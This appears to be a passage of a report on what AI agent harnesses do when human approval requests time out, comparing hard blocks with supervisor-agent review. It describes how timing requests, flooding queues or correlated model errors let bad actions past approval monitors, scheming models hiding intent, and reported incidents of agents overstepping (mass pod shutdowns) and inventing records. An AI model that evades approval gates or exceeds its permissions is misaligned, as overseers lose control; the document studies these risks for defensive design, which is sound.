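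A separate status for expired requests prevents this. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* likewise treats approval, rejection and timeout as three outcomes. For deferred actions, Errico requires a second record when the wait ends, whether in a decision or a timeout. An auditor can then see why the system paused the action and what happened to it.

For training, expired requests should count as neither approvals nor refusals. But excluding them all would leave few examples of night-time requests, which are the ones a supervisor agent would have to handle. The company could ask the director to judge a sample of expired requests the next day, using the facts available when each request was made, and train on those answers.

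Sometimes, though, an approver lets a request expire as a way of refusing it. The director might open the request at 02:01, dislike it and let it run out. The payment would stop, and the log would correctly list the request as "expired", but it wouldn't show that someone had refused it, who they were or why. The harness can record whether an approver opened the request, and the company can require anyone who did to answer it later. This won't settle every case, because a person can open a message without reading it.

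### Doing nothing causes harm

Rejecting an action is safe only if the situation is safe without it. Suppose a security agent detects at 02:00 that somebody is copying the customer database to an unknown server. The agent asks for approval to cut the connection, because doing so would also take the company's web shop offline. Nobody answers, the harness rejects the request at 02:05, and the copying continues until morning.

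A hard block can also prevent an agent from either finishing a task or undoing it. For example, an agent moving a database may have locked the old copy before the new one was ready, so customers can't place orders. Finishing the move requires approval, and unlocking the old copy may too, because that also changes a live system.

Another experiment by Sankar and colleagues gives some idea of how much work stops when nobody can approve changes. The agents could read customers' records and public data, but could not change anything or get permission to do so. When the researchers gave them harmful instructions directly, the guard reduced the attacks' success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

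Nearly all of that loss came from tasks that required changes. Such tasks failed in travel, finance and legal work, and in the medical tests the guard blocked agents even from registering patients. In the phone-company tests, which rarely required changes, success stayed at about 75%. A hard block at night would reduce success less than this experiment suggests, because an agent can get approvals during the day and many of its changes won't need approval. The experiment also didn't count harm from leaving a task undone, such as a continuing data leak.

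If inaction causes an expensive failure, managers may exempt the agent from needing approval. It is better to approve specific emergency actions in advance. The security agent could be allowed to disconnect one server for 30 minutes while it phones the engineer on call. If the agent is wrong, the shop loses half an hour of sales. For a migration, the person who approves the job should also approve the steps for undoing it, so that the agent can restore the old copy at any time. Munirathinam similarly proposes letting an agent that is told to stop mid-task complete the smallest step needed to leave the system safe.

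These permissions have to be narrow, because an agent can mistake an ordinary problem for an emergency or do too much in response. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs). Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A general permission to "shut down anything dangerous" could have let them through.

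### What hospitals learned from hard stops

Hospitals have tested similar blocks on prescriptions. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied a block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the software stopped the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers deliberately made certifying inconvenient and called the design a "nearly hard stop". In the comparison group, a pharmacist intervened, which was the hospitals' usual procedure.

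Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders triggered 342 alerts. Clinicians in the blocked group didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had been late to receive a drug they needed. None was harmed, although International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. The board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so clearly better that it would be unethical to deny it to the comparison group.

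The trial's measure of success has the same weakness as a log that treats silence as refusal. The researchers counted any failure to reorder the drug within ten minutes as the desired response, whether the clinician had changed the treatment for a good reason or had given up. The 57.2% is good evidence that the block changed what clinicians ordered, but not that all those changes were right.

The hospital trial is only partly comparable to the 02:00 transfer. The hospital block applied only to a combination known to be dangerous, while a hard block after a timeout stops every unanswered request, most of which may be harmless. The clinicians were also present and could override the block, but nobody can override it for the director, who is asleep. On the other hand, a late payment is usually much less serious than a late drug, and the finance agent can ask again at 08:00. The trial therefore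 can't be used to estimate a rate of harm for AI agents, but it does show that a block can work as intended and still delay legitimate cases its designers hadn't allowed for.

Powers and colleagues at Yale noted workarounds to hard stops in a 2018 systematic review of 32 studies. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that hard stops worked better in three of the four studies that compared them with alerts users could override. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm.

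Three of the ten studies that asked about users' experience found that people disliked the hard stops and got around them:

- Clinicians had to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Recording did not improve, and some clinicians reported avoiding the template.
- Researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered a stop.
- Many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this left inaccurate or contradictory records.

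An employee who enters a $1,200 invoice as two $600 payments would be doing much the same thing. Nobody reviews the purchase, and the log inaccurately shows a single bill as two small, separate ones.

Where users accepted hard stops more readily, studies attributed this to users' involvement in the design, repeated revisions and quick responses to complaints. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the medication safety organisation ISMP, also recommends including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops. For the finance agent, the staff who handle vendors' complaints should help decide which payments can wait overnight.

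The wider research on prescribing alerts is not strong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a later systematic review, found that most studies did not meet its quality criteria. Only two of the 13 randomised trials it assessed hid the upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants, a standard protection against bias.

### Somebody blocks the work on purpose

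Under a hard block, an attacker who can't approve anything can still stop an action by preventing anyone from answering in time. The simplest method is to flood the reviewers with requests. With Permit's default limits of 50 pending requests and five minutes per request, ten new requests a minute would keep the queue full. If the finance agent turns every emailed invoice into a payment request, an attacker could fill the queue by sending ten emails a minute.

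Limits like Permit's and Errico's protect the system from overload, but they can make the attack easier. Once the queue is full, genuine requests fail immediately instead of after five minutes. Without a limit, though, the director might wake up to hundreds of alerts and either miss the genuine payment or start approving requests without reading them.

An attacker could also use the flood to protect another crime, such as stealing the customer database. They could fill the queue first, so that the security agent's request to cut the connection expires or never gets in. The attacker might not need software, since a phone call that keeps the only available approver busy for five minutes has the same effect. These attacks block authorised use, which Saltzer and Schroeder count as a security violation.

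These scenarios follow from how approval queues work and are not reports of real attacks. But attacks can produce large numbers of blocked actions. In Sankar and colleagues' attack tests, the guard automatically denied 24,461 calls across six areas of work, so no person had to deal with them. If a company had sent each one to a reviewer, the genuine requests would have been very hard to find.

Fixed rules should therefore reject obviously invalid requests before they reach the queue. An invoice from an unknown sender, for example, doesn't need the director's attention at 02:00. The company can also limit how many open requests each agent and each outside sender may have, combine near-identical requests into one alert, and reserve places in the queue for emergencies. A security agent should have its own queue that emailed invoices can't enter.

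A jump in expired requests is also a useful warning. If five usually expire each night and 60 expire within an hour, the system should phone somebody who isn't an approver. That call has to use a different channel from the approval alerts, or the flood could bury it too.

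## How can supervisor review weaken the approval process?

Supervisor review keeps work moving when nobody answers, but it also gives an agent a second way to get approval. If the director doesn't answer a payment request, a hard block stops the payment just as a refusal would, while a supervisor agent can approve it. Anyone who wants the payment to go out may therefore do better if the director never answers.

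### When silence becomes a route to approval

Suppose the $5,000 invoice from Hallam Supplies is in dispute, but nobody has written this down. The director would refuse to pay it, but the supervisor agent would approve it. If the finance agent asks at noon, the director stops the payment, but if it asks at 02:00, the request times out and the supervisor lets the payment go out a few minutes later. The timing of the request decides the outcome, even though nobody has attacked the system.

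The argument that this weakens the approval gate has four premises:

1. The supervisor agent would approve at least one request that the absent person would have refused.
2. Its approval is enough to run the action.
3. Someone who wants the action to run can affect whether a person answers, for example by choosing when to ask.
4. That party can guess which requests the supervisor agent would approve, or can try often enough to find out.

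If all four are true, that party benefits more from silence than from an answer. The first two are enough for accidents like the one above.

Let *a* be the chance that a person answers in time, *h* the chance that this person approves the request, and *s* the chance that the supervisor agent approves it. The chance that the action runs is

*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Making an answer less likely raises this figure only if *s* is larger than *h*. With a hard block, *s* is zero, so keeping the director from answering can never make a payment more likely to go out. For the disputed invoice, *h* is zero and *s* is close to one, so the chance that the payment goes out is roughly the chance that nobody answers.

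A forger can benefit from the director's silence even if the supervisor agent has a better average record than the director. Suppose the director approves 20% of forged invoices and the supervisor agent approves 10%. A forger who knows only these rates should hope that the director answers. But the two may fail on different invoices. The director might approve familiar names without checking on a busy afternoon, while the supervisor agent might miss anything that nobody wrote down. A forger who learns this can time each invoice to reach the reviewer more likely to approve it. The director's silence can help the forger unless the director would also approve everything the supervisor agent approves, and a company can't check that in advance for every possible request.

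An agent can also try both reviewers. If the director refuses a payment at 16:00, the finance agent still has an unpaid invoice and may resubmit the request at 02:00, when it could time out and go to the supervisor agent. With the same error rates of 20% and 10%, and assuming the two reviewers' errors are independent, a forged invoice sent once to each has a 28% chance of being approved. The harness should therefore never send the supervisor agent a request that a person has already refused, even in an altered form.

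Security engineers call a related weakness the "confused deputy". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes it as an agent that lacks a permission asking an agent that has it to act, and the second agent taking the request as legitimate. According to the report, developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. The supervisor agent is an obvious deputy because it can approve the finance agent's payment and the finance agent can't. Reid and colleagues recommend checking current authority at each privileged action, because an instruction from another agent doesn't prove that anyone authorised it.

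An approver may also let a request time out to avoid responsibility for it. A director who would rather not sign a payment to a friend's company can ignore the request and let the supervisor agent approve it. The log will correctly show that no person approved the payment. A hard block prevents this because the company isn't paid until a person signs.

Until a fix in April 2026, a flaw in OpenClaw's timeout fallback (CVE-2026-42423) let through commands that required explicit approval. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42423* (2026) classifies the flaw as "failing open".

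Training can weaken the approval process without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues warn that training an agent against an evaluator's verdicts rewards behaviour that exploits the evaluator's weaknesses. If a company trained its finance agent on completed payments, and requests made at night succeeded more often, the training would favour asking at night. No published study appears to have looked for this pattern.

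The argument fails if the supervisor agent may only refuse or hold requests, because the second premise is then false and *s* is zero, as with a hard block. A requester who keeps the director away gets only a refusal or a delay, and a person still has to say yes before any money moves. A company could accidentally undo this protection by letting a hold turn into an approval when its own deadline passes. It could also do so by letting the supervisor agent narrow a request, because paying $1,000 of a disputed invoice still moves money without a person's approval. The drawback is that a supervisor agent that can't approve will leave good payments waiting until morning, much as a hard block does.

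### When both models make the same mistake

A forged invoice that fools the finance agent may also fool the supervisor agent. The supervisor agent only receives payments that the finance agent has already proposed, so a company needs to know how often the supervisor catches the finance agent's mistakes. The supervisor's miss rate on bad requests in general may not predict this well.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

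*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The part before the plus sign is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest comes from the correlation. The table applies the formula to 1,000 forged invoices, assuming the finance agent falls for 100 of them.

| Supervisor agent | Forgeries that fool both | Share of the finance agent's mistakes that it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10%, errors unrelated | 10 | 10% |
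| Misses 10%, correlation 0.26 | 33 | 33% |
| Misses 10%, correlation 0.36 | 42 | 42% |
| Misses 5%, correlation 0.36 | 29 | 29% |

The invoices are invented, but the two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured on true-or-false claims, using one method of reading a verdict from a model's internal activity. The average was 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. At 0.36, a supervisor agent that misses one forgery in ten overall would approve about four in ten of the forgeries that had already fooled the finance agent.

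*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found a large overlap in errors in a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. More accurate models had more similar errors, so using better models may not solve the problem, although they make fewer errors.

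Models' errors seem to be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Adding more supervisor agents helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by how their meanings relate. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, while the same measure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

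Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that every model in a large panel will fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, about two and a half times as many as predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

These tests cover knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure how often two models would approve the same bad payment. Some of the overlap may come from the answer keys. If the official answer is wrong or debatable, good models will be marked wrong together. This is more likely with Kohli's sentences, because people disagreed about many of them. But a forged invoice gives both models the same misleading text, which is a reason to expect more overlap than on an ordinary quiz.

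### Models that go easy on their own kind

A supervisor agent may also favour text from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families chose between pairs of answers. The study compared different judges' choices on the same answers, so that a family wouldn't look biased just because it writes well. Each family's judge chose its own family's answers more often than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may explain much of this, since judges also tended to prefer text they found easier to predict.

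Not all models have this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, while some weaker Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B marked its own output down. Choosing the better of two answers also differs from deciding whether a payment is safe. A bias of a few percentage points would probably matter only for borderline requests, where the finance agent's written reason could change the decision.

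A larger effect appears when a model judges an action within the conversation that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions either as a follow-up to their own work or in a new conversation. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the follow-up. In one setting, a model was five times as likely in the follow-up to approve a code change that had followed planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 in the follow-up.

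The bias came from where the action appeared in the conversation, and telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A builder can therefore avoid most of the bias by starting a new conversation and presenting the request as outside material. Tests can easily miss the bias because it is weaker or absent when a model judges prepared examples from another source, so a company should test its supervisor agent on actions the real finance agent has proposed, in the format the harness will use.

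### How far separation helps

A company can reduce the overlap by separating the two agents' roles, their models or their evidence.

Separate roles help with the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. They also help with the pressure to finish the task, which led OpenAI to use a separate reviewer, but not when both agents rely on the same false document.

Using a different model family for the supervisor agent may help only a little. In measurements by Gorbett and colleagues, two models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. Another way of reading the models' verdicts reversed the order, with 8.4% for the same family and still 8.9% for different families. The last row of the table suggests that accuracy can matter more, because halving the supervisor agent's miss rate prevents more joint mistakes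 than switching to another family at the same miss rate. A different developer alone is therefore not a good reason for a company to choose a weaker supervisor agent.

Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models, but they describe a case in which it failed. In mid-2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another was asked to look it up and created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A supervisor agent from yet another company could make the same mistake if it accepted the file as evidence.

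Giving the supervisor agent independent evidence looks more promising. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that AI reviewers reading separate records rarely approved the same fraud in tests of payment approval. If the supervisor agent gets its facts from the vendor register and the delivery records, a forged invoice has to match records that the forger may not control. This works only for recorded facts, so it wouldn't reveal the director's unwritten dispute with Hallam Supplies.

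Separation is also weak protection against an agent that hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and that human and automated testers misled it into approving some commands. They also say it doesn't defend against scheming, in which a model strategically conceals its intent. Such a model could write an innocent-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. A person who sees only the request could miss the same things, so this is a limit of approval gates in general. However, a director may have other grounds for suspicion, such as a phone call from a vendor that morning.

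### Why people may answer less

A director who ignores approval requests under a hard block soon hears from unpaid vendors. If a supervisor agent reviews those requests instead, most of the payments go out and nobody complains. The director then has less reason to answer an alert at dinner, and each ignored request that turns out well makes the next one easier to ignore.

The director of the company that receives 200 payment requests a month answers 150 of them. If supervisor review leads the director to answer only 60, the supervisor agent decides the other 140, even though the company set it up as a fallback for nights and nobody chose to make it the main approver.

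No published study appears to have measured whether people answer fewer requests once an AI fallback exists, but research on reliance on automation makes it plausible that they do. Reid and colleagues summarise several well-studied effects besides approval fatigue. People who trust automated output stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when the output is wrong. Over time, they can also lose the skills that the review requires. These problems can continue for a long time before a failure exposes them.

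Supervisor review after a timeout doesn't reduce the number of alerts the director gets, because every request still goes to the director first. It also adds flags for the director to check. An AI reviewer that handled routine requests first could strengthen the process by leaving people time for the difficult ones.

### Flags that nobody reads

Checking a flagged payment might take three minutes, so 50 flags a month would take two and a half hours and 140 would take seven. A company that couldn't answer its approval requests in time may not have time to read its flags either. The director can also put off flags more easily, because the money has already been sent and waiting another week holds nothing up.

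When the director does open the list, each entry comes with a decision and a sensible reason, such as "known account, invoice unpaid". Seeing the supervisor agent's decision first makes it harder for the director to reach a different one. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents voting in a group see one another's answers only after giving their own. The company could likewise show the director the facts and ask for a decision before revealing the supervisor agent's, at least for a sample of flagged payments.

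A company can also test whether anyone is reading the flags. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. The company could add a few invented entries to the flag list each month, each with a wrong account number and no real money behind it. If the director clears them all, the flags aren't preventing errors.

Reid and colleagues also advise setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They suggest reserving some decisions for people so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills. A company that followed this advice would lose some of the speed that supervisor review was supposed to provide.

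### When the exception becomes routine

Hospitals have had a similar problem with emergency access to patients' records. Doctors sometimes urgently need the record of a patient not assigned to them, so many hospitals let staff override the normal limits if they give a reason. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system in 2006 and found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Checking the log for misuse wasn't feasible because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were stock phrases or uninformative.

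A supervisor agent could fill a log in the same way. Its reasons may be longer and more fluent than a busy nurse's, but an auditor would learn little from 140 versions of "known account, invoice unpaid." The comparison has limits, because the hospital staff were people doing their jobs. Heavy use of an override doesn't mean most uses were wrong, because the normal rules may not have fit the work. Røstad and Edsberg thought hospitals could use the more informative reasons to reduce the need for overrides. The finance team could use its flags the same way. If most come from one vendor's evening invoices, billing earlier in the day might remove the need for supervisor review of those payments.

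AI reviewers can quickly become routine. About a week after Auto-review's public release, Trębacz and colleagues reported that it already accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI, and that its share was growing. OpenAI wanted people to use it, so this doesn't show a safeguard weakening, but it does suggest that a company shouldn't expect supervisor review to stay rare just because its policy calls it a fallback. The company should decide in advance what share of approvals may come from the supervisor agent, perhaps one in ten, and treat a higher share as a sign that it needs more approvers or different rules.

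### Who is responsible for an approval that no person gave?

Supervisor review can make it harder to determine who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose the supervisor agent approves a forged invoice and the company loses $5,000. The director was asleep, the finance agent relied on a convincing document, and the supervisor agent followed its instructions. The engineer who chose the fallback policy a year ago has left. Each step looks reasonable, so an investigation may find no single decision to blame. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and recommend assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong.

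The supervisor agent can't take responsibility for a payment, even if it has an employee's authority, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does. It would be fairest to hold responsible whoever gave the agent the power to approve payments, provided that this person knew the limits and could change them. Holding the sleeping director responsible for each payment would be unfair if the director never agreed to the arrangement. It might also lead the director to clear every flag quickly to make the record look complete.

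The company should put the supervisor agent's authority in writing, naming the person who granted it, the payments it covers, the date it ends and the person who must check the flags. If the authority expires every six months, somebody has to look at the results before renewing it. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to a named owner. If the finance agent and the supervisor agent share a service account, an auditor can't tell which of them approved the payment.

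### Does it meet a legal duty of human oversight?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" during use (quoted in INNOQ's *Article 14*). A natural person is a human being, so a supervisor agent can't be the overseer, however accurate it is. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

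That doesn't make every approval by a supervisor agent unlawful, because Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. It requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers did not extend the requirement for human confirmation to all high-risk systems.

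On this reading, supervisor review could comply if competent people oversee the whole arrangement and can step in. The case for compliance is weakest when the supervisor agent approves an irreversible action at 02:05, while nobody is awake to stop it. Delaying the action after approval would help, as long as a person is on duty during the delay. A hard block fits the duty more easily because it leaves the action undone until someone can decide. But a block alone isn't human oversight. Under either policy, a company whose reviewers never answer would have trouble showing that people oversee its system effectively.

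The duty applies only to high-risk systems. The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not paying a supplier, so the duty would apply much more clearly to an agent that rejected candidates overnight than to the finance agent.

Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before then through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, dated 8 July and published on 24 July. The law firm summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from Cuatrecasas, explains that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two starting dates:

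| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Companies also have little official guidance on what effective oversight involves. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until the duties apply and courts or regulators interpret them, nobody can say with confidence whether a supervisor agent's approval at night is compatible with Article 14.

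Some laws and contracts require a person to make certain decisions. A supervisor agent's approval can't meet that requirement, and a flag truthfully marking the approval as the agent's would be evidence that the company had broken it. The harness should either not send those requests to the supervisor agent or allow it only to refuse or hold them.

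## When is each fallback the better choice?

Rejecting actions when approval times out delays good ones, and sending them to a supervisor agent sometimes lets a bad one run. A company that can roughly estimate the dollar cost of each mistake can work out which policy costs less for a given kind of request.

### Pricing the two mistakes

The comparison needs six numbers, all of them for requests that have timed out.

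| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of requests that should not run | 1% | Assumed |
| *H* | Loss if one of those runs | $10,000 | Assumed |
| *D* | Loss from not running a good action in time | $20 | Assumed |
| *m* | Supervisor agent's miss rate | 11% | Anthropic's test with clearly dangerous commands |
| *f* | Supervisor agent's false denial rate | 1% | Assumed, near the 0.4% and 0.9% that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for programming work |
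| *c* | Cost of one review by the supervisor agent | $0.10 | Assumed |

A hard block never runs a bad action, so its average cost per request is the delay to the good ones:

(1 − *p*) × *D*

Under supervisor review, the company pays for the bad actions that the supervisor agent approves, the good ones it refuses, and the review:

*p* × *m* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D* + *c*

Supervisor review is therefore cheaper when

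(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *D* > *p* × *m* × *H* + *c*

The left side is the value of the good actions the supervisor agent lets through. The right side is the expected loss from the bad actions it lets through, plus the cost of the review. With the example values, the left side is $19.60 and the right side is $11.10, so supervisor review saves $8.50 per request. If *H*, the cost of a bad action, is $100,000, the right side rises to $110.10 and the hard block is much cheaper. The two policies cost the same when *H* is about $17,700.

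The result is also sensitive to *p*, which few companies know. With *H* at $10,000 and *p* at 10%, the left side is $17.82 and the right side is $110.10, so the hard block is the better choice. At that *H*, it remains the better choice as long as *p* is above about 1.8%, or one bad request in 57.

For the 02:00 transfer, *H* is $5,000 if the company loses the whole payment to a forger. If a delay costs $20, supervisor review is then cheaper as long as fewer than 3.5% of such requests are bad. But if the vendor doesn't mind waiting until 08:00, the delay might cost only $2, and the hard block is cheaper even when just 1% are bad. A $100 late fee favors supervisor review, raising the break-even loss to about $89,000.

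*D* is often smaller than it looks, because the agent can do other work in the meantime.

### How good the supervisor agent has to be

The 11% miss rate is for plainly dangerous commands. In the table, only the supervisor agent's error rates differ from the example values.

| Supervisor agent | Miss rate | False denial rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 11% | 1% | $17,700 |
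| Claude Code's full check, on real work | 17% | 0.4% | $11,500 |
| Its quick first filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | $27,300 |
| Claude Code's reviewer, vague instructions | 54% | 37% | $2,300 |
| The same reviewer, limits stated | 8% | 2% | $24,100 |
| A reviewer that shares many of the finance agent's mistakes | 42% | 1% | $4,600 |

On these figures, a supervisor agent shouldn't approve the $5,000 transfer if its instructions are vague or if it tends to fall for the same forgeries as the finance agent. The quick filter does better than the full check here, even though it refuses far more good actions, because refusing a $20 errand costs little compared with approving a $10,000 mistake.

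Stating the limits helps under either policy because it also improves the requests. When Yang and colleagues gave the limits to the working agents, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. A company should therefore write down its payment limits before it spends much time choosing a fallback.

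A reviewer can also have a low miss rate because it blocks actions without judging them. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the stronger model refused to give a verdict on any of the 197 requests that needed closer examination, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. A company using that reviewer would pay for a model and get something close to a hard block.

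The same costs can determine how confident the supervisor agent must be before it approves. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule for an agent that can act or ask a person. If asking costs *a* and a wrong action costs *w*, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *a*/*w*. At 02:05, asking a person means leaving the payment until morning, so *a* is roughly $20, the cost of the delay. If *w* is the $5,000 at stake, the supervisor agent should approve only if it is at least 99.6% sure. The 0.8 threshold in Agent Mesh's sample program would suit a mistake that costs only five times as much as the delay.

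The rule works only if "99.6% sure" means right 99.6% of the time, and *Act or Escalate?* shows that costs rise as stated confidence drifts from actual accuracy. A system's overall accuracy doesn't show how closely the two match. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, probably because the second system's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

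### Costs the formula misses

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but supervisor review gives anyone with a bad request a reason to send it when no human will answer. If that raised *p* from 1% to 2%, the hard block would become the cheaper policy when the loss is $10,000.

People may also answer fewer requests once a supervisor agent handles the ones they miss. If they answer 90% of requests under a hard block but 60% under supervisor review, the fallback handles 400 of every 1,000 requests instead of 100. For every 1,000 requests, the hard block would then cost about $1,980 and supervisor review about $4,520, even though supervisor review is cheaper for each request that times out. This assumes that people would have judged the extra 300 requests correctly and at no cost. If they would have approved bad requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, the company would lose less by leaving those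 300 requests to the supervisor agent.

The ten-cent cost of a review also excludes the time a person spends checking the flag. Three minutes of an accountant's time might cost $5, which would lower the break-even loss from $17,700 to about $13,200.

One wrong approval can lead to others. If a supervisor agent wrongly approves a change to a vendor's bank details, every later payment to that vendor will match the register. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a model of how many actions need human review. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. When the harm is 80% of the review cost, that share falls to 8%. The model is conceptual and nobody has fitted it to data, but it gives a reason to be stricter with actions that later checks will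 rely on.

Deciding which requests are bad can be difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 programming actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Real people might agree more or less than this. Turan notes that the problem is smaller where the truth eventually comes out, as it does with bank fraud. Forged invoices are therefore easier to count than risky server restarts, because engineers may never agree on which restarts were too risky.

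*H* is the weakest number in the formula because it is an average, and averages describe rare, extreme losses badly. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) discusses losses that follow a power law, where the chance of a loss above *x* falls roughly in proportion to 1/*x*^α. If α is below 1, the theoretical average is infinite. The average of a company's past losses then doesn't stabilize as the company records more of them, because a single new loss can outweigh all the earlier ones.

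Chen and Wang cite estimates of α between 0.7 and 1.2 for banks' operational losses, between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, and 0.65 for fraud detected in firms. At 0.65, losses ten times as large are 22% as common, so the large losses add up to more than the small ones. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found the infinite-mean pattern in cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 across business sectors. A company that has had ten small data leaks therefore can't use their average cost as *H* for an agent that can send out the whole customer database.

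Insurers deal with large losses partly by charging for the worst cases as well as the average. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) works through an agent that repairs a program and then changes a live database. It estimates that the expected loss is $6,453 and that the worst 5% of outcomes average about $18,327, which leads to an insurance price of $12,324. These figures come from scenarios because insurers have no record of claims for such agents yet. Charging for the worst 5% doesn't help when the average loss is infinite, because the average of the worst 5% is then infinite too.

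Capping the loss is more reliable. If the payment tool rejects any payment that is over $5,000 or would bring the night's total above $10,000, the company knows the most it can lose through that tool before morning and can use the formula. If nobody can name a cap for an action, the supervisor agent shouldn't be able to approve it.

### Using both policies in stages

A company can combine the two policies after making more attempts to reach a person. AWS suggests a second reviewer, management, or a safe default as fallbacks. A company can also try these in order, adding a supervisor agent before the final rejection.

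| Time | What happens to the transfer |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The director gets the approval request |
| 02:03 | The director gets a reminder by another channel, such as a phone call |
| 02:05 | The request goes to a second approver, if a delay would be expensive |
| 02:10 | The supervisor agent refuses the payment, holds it or prepares a draft, and the harness attaches the flag |
| 08:00 | The director gets any held payment, with current facts |
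| 09:00 | The harness rejects the payment if nobody has answered, and tells the agent |

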